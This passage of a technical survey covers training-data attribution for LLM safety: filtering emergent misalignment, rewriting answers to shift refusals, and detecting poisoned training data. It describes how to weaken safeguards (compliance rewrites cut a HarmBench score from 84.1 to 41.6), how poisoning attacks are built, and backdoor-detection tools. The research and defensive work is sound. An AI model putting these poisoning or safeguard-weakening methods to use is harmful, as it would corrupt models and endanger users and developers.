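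An attribution ranking can be useful even when deleting the selected examples fails. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to admit that a question has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for this behavior. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers could strongly increase or decrease the tendency, and the effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

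They repeated the test with refusal in Olmo 2. Deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked as most harmful to refusal left the score on one set of harmful requests almost unchanged, at 78.4 compared with 79.2. Replacing the answers it ranked as most helpful with refusals raised the score to 88.0, whereas doing the same to random examples gave 79.5. But the same change lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, from 51.6 to 25.2.

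These results don't contradict Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal can be filtered. Rosser and Lee removed 10% or 25% of the data, several times as much, and their best rankings came from probes and judges, not EK-FAC. But the two studies' results seem to conflict on rewriting, which worked for refusals and failed for bold type. This may be because removing the bold markers leaves the rest of an answer intact, including its assistant-like style, while replacing the answer with a refusal changes everything the example teaches.

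### When a content classifier is enough

A classifier or a language-model judge is the obvious choice when harmful examples look harmful and are mixed with harmless ones. In the test with financial advice, the judge found 97% of the risky examples, and removing them eliminated the misalignment. Attribution is more useful when every example is harmful and the developer needs to know which ones do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores beat WildGuard on datasets made up entirely of harmful advice, but that WildGuard changed the misalignment rate about as much as influence scores did when half the advice was sound.

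Attribution also helps when no classifier covers the harm, as with the biased biographies, or when the problem is which answer the dataset rewards. Even then, gradients may not be the best way to compute it. Probes beat gradient methods in both Olmo studies, and Kowal and colleagues got better results with internal representations of a trait than with standard influence functions. But a probe needs clear examples of the behaviour, so the developer must already know what to look for.

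When Rosser and Lee ranked training data for five behaviours, retraining the models cost more than any of the rankings, which makes the cost of the ranking method less important. The judge was the most expensive method they tried, and EK-FAC came second. A judge has to reread the data for every new behaviour, whereas EK-FAC can reuse its estimate of the curvature.

It is therefore worth checking whether deletion could work at all before retraining a series of models. The developer of the health assistant could adapt Rosser and Lee's coding experiment by fine-tuning the original model on a few thousand coding problems, then asking it the same questions about drugs. If it reassures users just as readily, deleting forum answers is unlikely to help, and the developer would do better to have pharmacists rewrite them.

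## Can one pipeline serve safety and capability alike?

In the influence formula, −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), only the first factor depends on f, the quantity the developer wants to measure. The Hessian H depends on the training loss, and the last factor depends on the document z. Luo and colleagues write that the formula holds for any differentiable f. A developer who has scored documents by their effect on exam questions can therefore replace one vector, ∇f(θ), to score them by their effect on harmful answers.

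Researchers already use one pipeline for both. *IF-CPS* (2026) applies influence functions to software that controls physical machinery. To find the training demonstrations behind unsafe movements, it replaces the prediction loss with a measure of how badly the machine breaks its safety limits and keeps the rest of the formula. *PRISM* (2026) tests one influence method in both roles, choosing a small fine-tuning set to improve general abilities and removing the examples behind emergent misalignment. The paper attributes the method's advantage to a better target direction, since the scoring is the same.

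### What a second target costs

Suppose the developer of the health assistant has 6,000 forum answers to score, 200 questions that physicians have answered well, and 200 sample answers that would harm a patient. Scoring the forum answers against the physicians' examples takes 6,200 gradients and one estimate of the Hessian. Scoring them against the harmful examples too takes another 200 gradients, or about 3% more. With a larger pool of forum answers, the percentage increase is smaller.

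*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that compresses each training gradient once, then stores a separate score for every pair of training example and target example. If some target examples measured skill and others measured harm, the developer could later weight them in any way without computing another gradient.

Sharing a pipeline saves less compute when a method's most compute-intensive step depends on the target. LiSSA has to restart its iterative calculation for each new target, and MAGIC needs another pass through training. The metagradients that MAGIC uses still serve both safety and capability, since researchers have used the same algorithm to improve one dataset and corrupt another.

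### Subtracting harm from capability

Scores are also linear in the target. The gradient of f − λg is ∇f − λ∇g, so a document's score for the combined target is its score for f minus λ times its score for g. If f measures capability and g measures harm, λ is the amount of capability the developer would give up to avoid one unit of harm.

Suppose document A is a detailed forum answer that explains a drug well and then tells the reader not to bother a doctor. Document B is a plain dosage table, and C is a short reply that sends the reader to a pharmacist. Positive scores mean that a document raises capability or harm:

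| Document | Capability | Harm | Capability − λ × harm, λ = 0 | Capability − λ × harm, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 1 | 5 |

The order is A, B, C when λ = 0 and C, B, A when λ = 2. B comes first for any λ between 1/3 and 1. A developer who can keep only one document might therefore choose any of the three, depending on λ, which the formula doesn't determine.

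Dropping the capability score and reversing the sign of the harm term ranks the documents from most to least harmful, which again gives A, B, C. In this example, a developer who cares only about capability and a person who wants a harmful model would both choose A first.

A developer needs to know how the gradients are scaled to interpret λ. Some software scales each target's gradient to length 1. If the harm gradient was originally ten times as long as the capability gradient, then λ = 2 on the scaled scores is equivalent to λ = 0.2 on the original ones. Some selection rules also aren't linear in the target. LESS, for instance, gives each training example its highest score on any one subject. Even when scores are linear in the target, the effect of one document can depend on which others are included, so adding up their scores can still give the wrong total effect.

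### Giving a harm a gradient

A developer can directly compute the loss on a correct exam answer and take its gradient, but a judgement that a free-text answer is misaligned has no gradient. To work around this, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from a model that had already become misaligned. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 9. The researchers then subtracted the question's average rating from each answer's rating and used the result to weight that answer's gradient.

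If three answers to a question have ratings of 8, 5 and 2, their weights are 3, 0 and −3. Anything the answers share, such as being advice written in English, mostly cancels out. The remaining gradient represents the difference between aligned and misaligned answers.

The technique draws heavily on capability research. The weighting resembles GRPO, a training algorithm from a paper on mathematical reasoning. Paulo and colleagues also cite a method for choosing instruction-tuning data when the measure of success has no gradient. If a program that checks mathematics answers replaced the judge, the same code could select data for teaching mathematics.

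### Sorting bad advice from worse

Paulo and colleagues, most of whose experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, fine-tuned it on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Before this, the judge considered over 95% of its answers to the test questions aligned. Afterwards, about 45% were misaligned. The team then removed a fifth of the training examples in several ways and retrained with 12 random seeds each time:

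| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

The influence ranking could be used to raise or lower the misalignment rate, but the increase was about twice as large as the decrease. A model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time is still unusable. Every example was bad advice, so deleting some could only make the remaining set a little less harmful.

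The contrast was larger when the team trained on one tenth of the data at a time. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about as much. Part of the difference may come from how well each model learned the task. Training on only the least influential fifth also reduced bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%.

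One of the most influential examples tells an aspiring digital marketer to avoid courses, post at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Both examples fit the team's finding that influential examples tend to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong. But selecting examples by those properties changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did, so the properties explain only part of the influence ranking.

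The comparison is somewhat unfair to WildGuard, which correctly classified all 5,900 examples as harmful. Paulo and colleagues therefore had to rank them by its confidence, which nobody had calibrated for ranking. When they mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Even so, removing the fifth of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the models slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top fifth, apparently because EK-FAC's included the most damaging examples.

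In Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice, however, EK-FAC did little better than random removal. Paulo and colleagues' target contrasted good answers with bad ones, which might explain the difference, but neither experiment tested the effect of that contrast separately.

### Does one model's ranking suit another?

If one set of scores worked for every model, both safety and capability work would need less computation. Paulo and colleagues compared rankings from Olmo, Qwen and Llama models. Most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some had negative correlations on career and educational advice. Two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the disagreement.

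The retraining results were more encouraging than the correlations. Filtering Olmo's data with scores from other models usually helped, though less than filtering with Olmo's own scores. Scores did not always transfer well between models of the same family or of similar size. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, scores could transfer well from one size to another but poorly in the opposite direction.

Luo and colleagues found more agreement between models when the target was a model's willingness to admit ignorance. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples with each of four models and compared the top and bottom 1,600. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 models shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Rewriting examples selected with the smaller Olmo model also worked for the other three models, generally with much larger effects than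 rewriting random examples. A small model's scores therefore seem good enough for a first search, but a developer who wants the strongest effect should usually score the data with the model they plan to train.

### Concept Influence: a direction in place of examples

Kowal and colleagues give an example in which a target's wording distorted the scores. They fine-tuned a model on misaligned opinions and asked it about revenge. Its violent answer also mentioned identity verification and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

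Concept Influence instead uses a direction v in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as being "evil". The target becomes the strength of the activation a(x) along that direction, v · a(x), and its gradient replaces ∇f in the formula. With this target, the highest-ranked training text for the answer about revenge concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The full method takes as long as an ordinary influence function, because it still needs the Hessian and a gradient for every training example. Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions by leaving out parts of the calculation:

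1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does.
2. Ignore how the parameters connect the test text with the training text. The score then depends on whether training on an example would push the activations along v.
3. Approximate that push by comparing the activations for the training answer with those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. This is called Projection Difference.
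4. Leave out the model's own answer as well, so the score is just v · a(x) for the training example. This is called Vector Filter.

For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference took 142 and Vector Filter took 57, so Vector Filter was about 20 times faster than Concept Influence. The time for Concept Influence doesn't include estimating the Hessian, which the other two methods don't need.

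Vector Filter doesn't account for how much the model already behaves like a training example. Suppose two training answers measure 5.0 and 3.0 along the "evil" direction, while the model's own answers to those prompts measure 4.8 and 0.5. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher. Projection Difference subtracts the model's scores, leaving 0.2 and 2.5, and ranks the second higher because the model already behaves much like the first.

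Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning sets, each half sound and half misaligned. Concept Influence separated the two halves better than ordinary influence functions did on all four. On insecure code, a model trained on the full set had an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while one trained on a high-influence subset scored about 10. The methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as it did for medical advice and opinions. On flawed mathematics problems, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

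### A trade-off on real conversations

The team also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Both scores generally rose with more data.

They then ranked the conversations by harm alone and trained on the safest ones. Trained on the safest 5% according to Vector Filter, the model still scored 67 for following instructions and only 0.8 for "evil". They didn't need a second score for capability here, apparently because most of the data added little to what the model learned from the safest 5%.

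Some of the improvement in safety probably comes from training on less data. The harm was also small to begin with, at 2.3 out of 100. Still, the experiment shows that choosing data by a safety ranking needn't reduce capability when useful examples are plentiful, and that the method that needs the least compute can be the best on ordinary data.

### Changing the reward

A developer can also subtract harm from the training reward instead of a document's score. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, do this for preference training. If r is the original reward for an answer and s measures how strongly the answer expresses an unwanted concept, the new reward is

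r′ = r − λs

Suppose an unsafe answer has a reward of 2.0 and a concept score of 0.8, and a refusal has a reward of 1.5 and a score of 0.1. With λ = 1, subtracting the scores gives new rewards of 1.2 and 1.4, so training now favours the refusal. Reversing the sign of λ would strengthen the concept instead, so the same method serves both purposes. It doesn't use an influence function.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the accepted and rejected answers in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, to find out which concepts the dataset teaches. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many patterns that people can often interpret, and predicted which patterns would become more or less common after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes, and for 58% when they were made for particular kinds of prompt.

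The analysis showed that parts of Dolci, much like the preference data for Olmo 2, teach models to comply with unsafe requests. The same training improved general accuracy and made models less likely to refuse harmless requests. Dolci as a whole therefore resembles document A in scoring high on both capability and harm.

Of the methods the team tried, changing the reward came closest to keeping the benefits without the harm. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests while limiting refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the gain in accuracy. Raising λ made the models safer but somewhat less accurate. Filtering the data can only stop a model from learning a behaviour, whereas changing the reward can teach the opposite behaviour more strongly than the data does.

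Other behaviours were harder to separate. When the team targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold type, the model also used fewer tables and emoji. They tried to prevent four specific problems, including invented links to sensitive resources and flattering replies to people with theories about physics. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. When the team tried to reduce flattery in general, it fell roughly to its level before preference training, and stronger attempts mainly reduced accuracy. By contrast, the team could easily make a model more playful, though its capability fell roughly linearly as λ increased.

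### Changing the answers

Luo and colleagues change the last factor of the formula, the document's gradient, by rewriting the answer in a training example. They found that replacing the original answer with an admission of ignorance turned an example's influence on the model's willingness to admit ignorance from harmful to helpful.

For the larger Olmo 2 model, rewriting 1,600 such examples raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer from 46.9% to 63.3%. Rewriting random examples raised it to 50.2%. The model also declined more questions it should have answered, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Influence scores found better examples to rewrite than TRAK, gradient similarity or a probe did. The probe often chose examples that already admitted ignorance, which left little to improve.

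The same procedure can also weaken a safeguard. When Luo and colleagues replaced influential answers with statements of compliance, the same model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 84.1 to 41.6. Replacing random answers lowered it only to 63.1. Rewriting answers to be safer raised the original score only to 85.9, though there was less room to improve. On another set of requests, replacing random answers weakened refusals about as much as replacing influential ones, so ranking by influence doesn't always help.

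Document A would be a good candidate for rewriting because it explains the drug well but discourages the reader from seeing a doctor. With a single combined score, the developer can only accept or reject the whole document. With separate safety and capability scores, the developer could see that it is worth correcting.

### Influence with no chosen target

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing a behaviour at all. They measure how far each training step moves the parameters towards their final values. If θₜ are the current parameters, Δₜ is the change at this step and θ* are the final parameters, the contribution is

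2Δₜ · (θ* − θₜ) − ‖Δₜ‖²

which equals the reduction in the squared distance to θ*. Suppose a model with two parameters starts at (0, 0) and will finish at (10, 0). A step to (1, 0) reduces the squared distance from 100 to 81, so it contributes 19. A step to (0, 1) increases it to 101 and contributes −1.

They split these contributions among individual passages for 18 versions of the Pythia models. Literature tended to contribute more early in training, while science and computing tended to contribute more later. When they instead measured influence on the loss for a particular subject, the pattern depended on the subject and often disappeared.

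This measure can help researchers study how training progresses, but it can't separate safety from capability. The final parameters contain the model's bad habits along with its skills, so a passage that taught the model to insult people can score as high as one that taught it algebra. Reversing the sign of the score doesn't help either, because moving away from the final parameters could remove the insults, the algebra or both.

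### Where the symmetry ends

The same mathematics applies to capability and harm, but developers have better targets for capability. They can download thousands of exam questions with correct answers and use them before the model has the skill. Paulo and colleagues' safety target required a model that was already misaligned. With Kowal and colleagues' low-compute methods, developers can examine data before fine-tuning, but they still have to think of the trait in advance.

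Many harms also depend on context, so a model may need to refuse one request and answer another that uses nearly the same words. Luo and colleagues suspect that their safer models also refused many harmless questions because their set of harmful requests was broad. Flattery is harder still, because a developer wants the model to stop agreeing with false claims while remaining polite and agreeing with true ones.

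Some harms are easier to specify than some capabilities. *IF-CPS* can define harm precisely because engineers write a machine's safety limits as inequalities, such as a minimum distance from a wall. Some capabilities, such as writing well or comforting a patient, are as hard to measure as most harms. The dividing line is therefore how easy a behaviour is to specify, rather than whether it is a capability or a harm. Still, the abilities companies compete on tend to be easy to specify, and many of the harms that worry safety researchers are not.

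Commercial incentives probably widen the gap. A company can advertise a higher exam score, but the people who benefit when it prevents a harmful answer often never find out. The company also chooses λ. In the example with three documents, any value below 1/3 ranks A, the most harmful document, first, so a company could compute harm scores for every document and still train on A.

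## Can attribution help someone poison a training set, and help others catch it?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Attribution could help an attacker choose which documents to plant or change, but so far this has worked reliably only on small image classifiers. Attribution has been more useful for finding poison, though most of the evidence for this also comes from small models.

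### From Koh and Liang to Infusion

Using attribution to poison a training set goes back to Koh and Liang, who asked how a model's predictions would change if someone slightly altered a training example's content instead of its weight. They tested this on a two-class image classifier, altering one or a few training images and retraining only the last layer. Other researchers later used influence estimates to design fake ratings that promote an item in a recommender system.

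Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, tried a larger version. They trained a small classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, slightly altered 100 of them (0.2%), and repeated the last tenth of training. In each attempt, they wanted the classifier to give one test photograph a label they had chosen. The probability of that label rose in all 2,000 attempts, by 23 percentage points on average.

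The classifier gave the chosen label in 37% of attempts, up from 10%. The starting figure was 10% because the team tried all ten labels on each of 200 photographs, including the label the classifier already gave. Of the 1,800 attempts to change the label, 547 (30%) succeeded.

A cruder attack, which replaced 100 training images with mislabelled copies of the test photograph, usually raised the probability of the chosen label more than the subtle alterations did, although the alterations were competitive in some cases. The alterations had only a weak effect on a classifier with a different design, and their effect generally shrank when the team repeated more of the training.

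The language results are preliminary. Rosser and colleagues altered 100 of the last 64,000 children's stories used to train a model with 8 million parameters, trying to make it predict one animal's name in place of another's. The chosen name usually became more likely, but the model's top prediction changed in only about 0.1% of places. The changes were easy to see, since they replaced about a tenth of each story's tokens and could produce nonsense. In a separate test on simple ciphers, the method mostly amplified behaviour the model had already learned. Rosser and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence current attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

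### What an attacker would need

Influence estimates require gradients, so the attacker needs a model whose parameters they can read. Models with public parameters make this requirement easy to meet, but the model must also resemble the one the attacker wants to corrupt. The attacker also needs text similar to the real training data, a way to get their documents into the training set, and enough computing power. The stronger metagradient attack by Engstrom and colleagues requires the actual training set and training procedure.

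Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. An attacker who has to guess the procedure may therefore succeed less often than those papers report.

Most attackers probably only need to get their examples into the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes fine-tuning experiments in which planted examples made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and adding more clean data made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to its gradients.

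An attacker who can add openly harmful examples therefore does not need attribution, because simple poisoning is enough. Attribution might still help if a filter would catch those examples, because a document altered using attribution can encourage a behaviour without displaying it. But nobody has shown that this works well on a language model of useful size.

### Tracing a known failure

If a poisoning attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset, poison gets harder to find as datasets grow. A hundred poisoned examples make up 1% of a set of 10,000 but only 0.001% of a set of 10 million. Someone who read 1,000 examples at random would see about ten of them in the smaller set and almost certainly none in the larger one.

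A failure gives the search a starting point. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, built a tool that starts from one input the model got wrong and works backwards:

1. For each training example, compute a gradient that estimates how forgetting the example would change the model's last layer.
2. Split the examples into two groups with similar gradients.
3. Train the model briefly to forget one group, then try the failed input again.
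4. If the model is still at least as confident in its wrong answer, clear that group and split the remaining examples again.

Against one attack on CIFAR-10, making the model forget an unpoisoned group of training examples lowered the loss on the wrong answer from 0.09 to 0.02, while making it forget a poisoned group raised the loss to 6.91. The difference is large enough for the tool to rule out unpoisoned groups with confidence.

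Shan and colleagues tested the tool on image and malware classifiers with six kinds of attack. In every setting, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. A search took 2 to 209 minutes on one processor. The poison it missed did little damage. In an attack on face recognition, removing the missed examples lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random lowered it by 1.02%.

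Ordinary influence functions did much worse. Against a simple attack on CIFAR-10, both their precision and the share of poison they found were below 69%. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four processors. Shan and colleagues think the accuracy was poor because poisoned examples work as a group and each contributes little. Forty forum posts that repeat one false claim cause the same problem, and testing whole groups avoids it.

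These were fairly easy conditions, since several of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. The same accuracy is unlikely for the health assistant, a language model with only a few dozen planted posts in its training data.

### Finding the target of an attack

Often the developer doesn't know that an attack has happened. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) look for inputs whose answers depend unusually strongly on a few training examples. Most answers depend a little on many examples, but if an attacker has forced an answer by planting only a few, those few must have an exceptionally strong influence on it.

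For each input they check, they score every training example and convert each score v into

(v − median) / Q

Here Q is a measure of the scores' spread that a few extreme values can't distort. They then rank the inputs by, say, their tenth-highest converted score. If that score is 4 for an ordinary question about headaches and 15 for a question about a certain drug, the developer should first look at the drug question and the training examples with the highest scores for it.

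The scores come from a version of TracIn that divides every gradient by its length, so that it doesn't overlook poison the model has learned thoroughly. Once they have a target, Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the most extreme examples, retrain, and repeat until the model gets the target right. They tested removal against four published attacks:

| Attack | Poisoned share of data | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success before removal |
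|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, hidden trigger | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| Images, hidden trigger | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews, one target | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% |
| Images, one target | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by at most 0.2 points. The attacks' success rate on the chosen target fell to zero, but only because the procedure runs until that happens. Other inputs with the same hidden trigger are a better test because the procedure had not examined them. The success rate on these inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images.

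Even a tiny false-alarm rate adds up when nearly all the data are clean. In the image attack with a hidden trigger, the procedure removed about 130 of the 150 poisoned images along with about 50 clean ones. Losing 50 good images out of nearly 10,000 hardly affects the classifier. But if each image had a different named contributor, more than a quarter of the people suspected would be innocent.

The search is also slow. In the film-review experiment, which used a language model with 125 million parameters, checking one input took about 2.5 hours on an old processor, even when five inputs shared the training gradients. At that rate, 1,000 inputs would take over three months. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore do a rough first pass with fewer checkpoints and save the full calculation for the most suspicious tenth or so of the inputs. The method can miss attacks that need very few examples, and attacks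 so large that the poison no longer looks unusual.

### Screening without a target, and removing the poison

Some tools don't need a target because they look for unusual training examples. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely an example's gradient spreads over different directions. The score is 0 if all of the gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over the 16 strongest. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, perhaps because they train the model on both the ordinary task and a hidden response. Strictly speaking, this isn't attribution, because the score doesn't connect the example to any behaviour.

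On Llama-2-7B, the tool found every poisoned example in 16 tests, and the attacks no longer worked after filtering. But on one of the four datasets, over 40% of the examples it flagged were clean. Every poisoned answer invited the user to click a malicious link, so a text search might have found them too. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, screening the 6,000 forum answers would take at most five minutes.

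In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) fine-tune summarisation models on data containing poisoned summaries, then find the training examples with the most influence on 1,000 clean documents. They check these examples for signs of poisoning, such as toxic language or claims that contradict the source. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flag are poisoned. The influence calculation takes less than an hour on one processor for a model with 400 million parameters.

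Instead of retraining from scratch, a developer can continue training the poisoned model to raise its loss on the flagged examples. This takes between a sixth and a quarter of the computation of full retraining and reverses about 85% of the change in behaviour on average. For a harmful medical claim, the remaining 15% could matter a great deal, so full retraining is safer when the developer has enough compute.

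### Who has the advantage?

An attacker and a developer can use the same formula, but they rarely have the same information:

| | Outside attacker | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A similar sample | The full set |
| Model | A substitute | The real model and its checkpoints |
| Training procedure | Often a guess | Known |
| Behaviour of interest | Chosen in advance | Often unknown until something fails |
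| Documents to consider | The few they can plant or alter | All of them |

The first three rows favour the developer. Influence rankings often differ between models, as Paulo and colleagues found with bad advice, so an attacker who works with a substitute model gets less accurate rankings. The developer can also retrain without a suspicious group and see how the model changes.

At least in fine-tuning, not knowing what the poison does hinders a developer's search more than the number of documents does. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, which costs about $16 at $2 per processor-hour. They were looking for ordinary data that weakens safety by accident, and they had examples of unsafe answers to compare it with. A developer who suspects poison but doesn't know what it does has no such examples.

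A company that downloads someone else's model without the training data can't trace the model's behaviour to particular documents, as its developer could. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences applied after training typically use the model's internals and a small clean dataset. The company can also test the model's behaviour. Thota and Nilizadeh found that poisoned summarisers were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones to small, meaning-preserving changes in the input.

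Rosser and colleagues point out that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to guard against every attempt. Shan and colleagues make the opposite point about investigations, where one successful trace can expose the attacker. That risk may deter some people, provided the trace leads to a person or an account.

### Records and checks

Once attribution has identified a forum answer as poison, the developer of the health assistant still needs records to show who supplied it. For each answer, the developer should record the account that posted it, the date of collection and any later edits. If thirty of forty suspicious posts came from accounts created on the same day, that is much stronger evidence of an attack than the attribution scores alone. Shan and colleagues regard keeping such records accurate and tamper-resistant as an open problem.

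Developers who keep records from training can also trace poison when they no longer have the data. *UTrace* (2024) addresses models trained on data from many users, where the poison may be spread over several accounts. It uses gradient similarity to trace a failure to particular users, and it doesn't need their data later if the developer stores the gradients during training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) addresses models that participants train together without pooling their data. In its method, the server saves some of the participants' updates. The paper also reports that the methods of Shan and colleagues and of Hammoudeh and Lowd work less well when the training data are unbalanced.

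Attackers can manipulate attribution scores too, so a developer should confirm any finding by retraining, compare it with a method that doesn't rely on gradients, and have a person inspect the flagged documents. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a limit on automatic deletion, after which a person has to investigate. Shan and colleagues want human confirmation before anyone assigns blame, because an attacker could stage a failure to frame an innocent supplier.

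## How accurate must scores be for choosing data, and how accurate for an audit?

A developer choosing training data can tolerate many wrong scores, but an auditor has to be right about particular documents. Two calculations show how much these requirements differ.

### Weak scores can improve a dataset

Suppose every document has a true value, the amount by which training on it would help with the target, and the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with these values. The scores then explain only 9% of the variance in value. If both are normally distributed, keeping the documents with the best scores raises the average value by

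r × i

where r is the correlation and i is the average score of the kept documents, in standard deviations above the pool's average. For the top 10%, i is 1.755, so the gain is 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 standard deviations per document. Keeping the top half would gain 0.24, and keeping the top 1% would gain 0.80.

Only about 22% of the kept documents truly belong to the best tenth, and about 29% are worse than the pool's average. But the errors in individual choices mostly cancel out over a large selection.

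This assumes that the errors are independent and that values are additive, so duplicates in the selection would reduce the gain. It also assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If a few documents have enormous errors, they will crowd the top of the ranking.

### Strong scores can fail an audit

Suppose 100 documents in a pool of a million are responsible for a harmful answer, and a test flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. It flags 90 responsible documents and 9,999 others, so under 1% of the 10,089 flagged documents are responsible.

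This is a good test by most standards. To be this accurate, it needs the responsible documents to score 3.6 standard deviations above the others on average, if scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. For half of the flagged documents to be responsible, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 11,000.

A smaller pool makes the flags much more reliable. If the auditor already knows that the problem came from the health forum, and 40 of its 6,000 answers are responsible, the same test flags 36 of them and about 60 others. So 38% of the flagged answers are responsible, which is still far too few to justify accusing anyone.

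This calculation also depends on additivity, because it treats each document as either responsible or not. If any large enough subset of the 100 documents would have produced the harmful answer, only the group as a whole is responsible.

### Do rankings find the data a model learned from?

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a controlled test of influence functions on pretraining data. They chose properties that a model should learn from identifiable sentences, such as the rule that makes "the boy hurt himself" correct and "the boy hurt herself" wrong. For each property, they followed four steps:

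1. Filter out the training sentences that have the property.
2. Train one model on all the text and another on the filtered text.
3. Keep the test items that only the first model gets right.
4. For each of these items, count how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences have the property.

The ranking ordered about 5 million sentences by how much more each one supported the correct version of the test item than the incorrect version. The models used the GPT-2 design. The table gives the average percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the largest training set (5.6 billion tokens). K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, and BM25 is the word-overlap baseline.

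| Correct and incorrect example | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", "There are all cars" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | Below K-FAC |
| "I'm not playing anymore", "I'm playing anymore" | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | Below K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?", "Which ran girls?" | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | Similar to K-FAC |
| "The boy hurt himself", "The boy hurt herself" | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |

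Facts, such as a country's capital, were harder. TrackStar did best, but no influence method exceeded 35% on general text or 26% on Wikipedia. BM25 did worse here, partly because the two versions differ only in the answer, so any sentence that named the right answer scored well.

Such rankings would help a developer who wanted more sentences of these kinds, since a random sample would contain very few. They would be much less useful to an auditor, because even in K-FAC's top tens, between 15% and 70% of the sentences lacked the property.

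Those sentences were not all mistakes. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Seeing "Paris" often could make a model more likely to answer "Paris" without teaching it anything about France. An auditor has to tell a real but indirect contribution from an error, and can't do that from the ranking.

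The retraining results were also unclear. After filtering, the Wikipedia model lost 261 correct answers but got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about one fact can stop the model from giving that text's content as a wrong answer about another. But they trained only one model per condition, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance.

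### Text that states a fact, and text that changes the model

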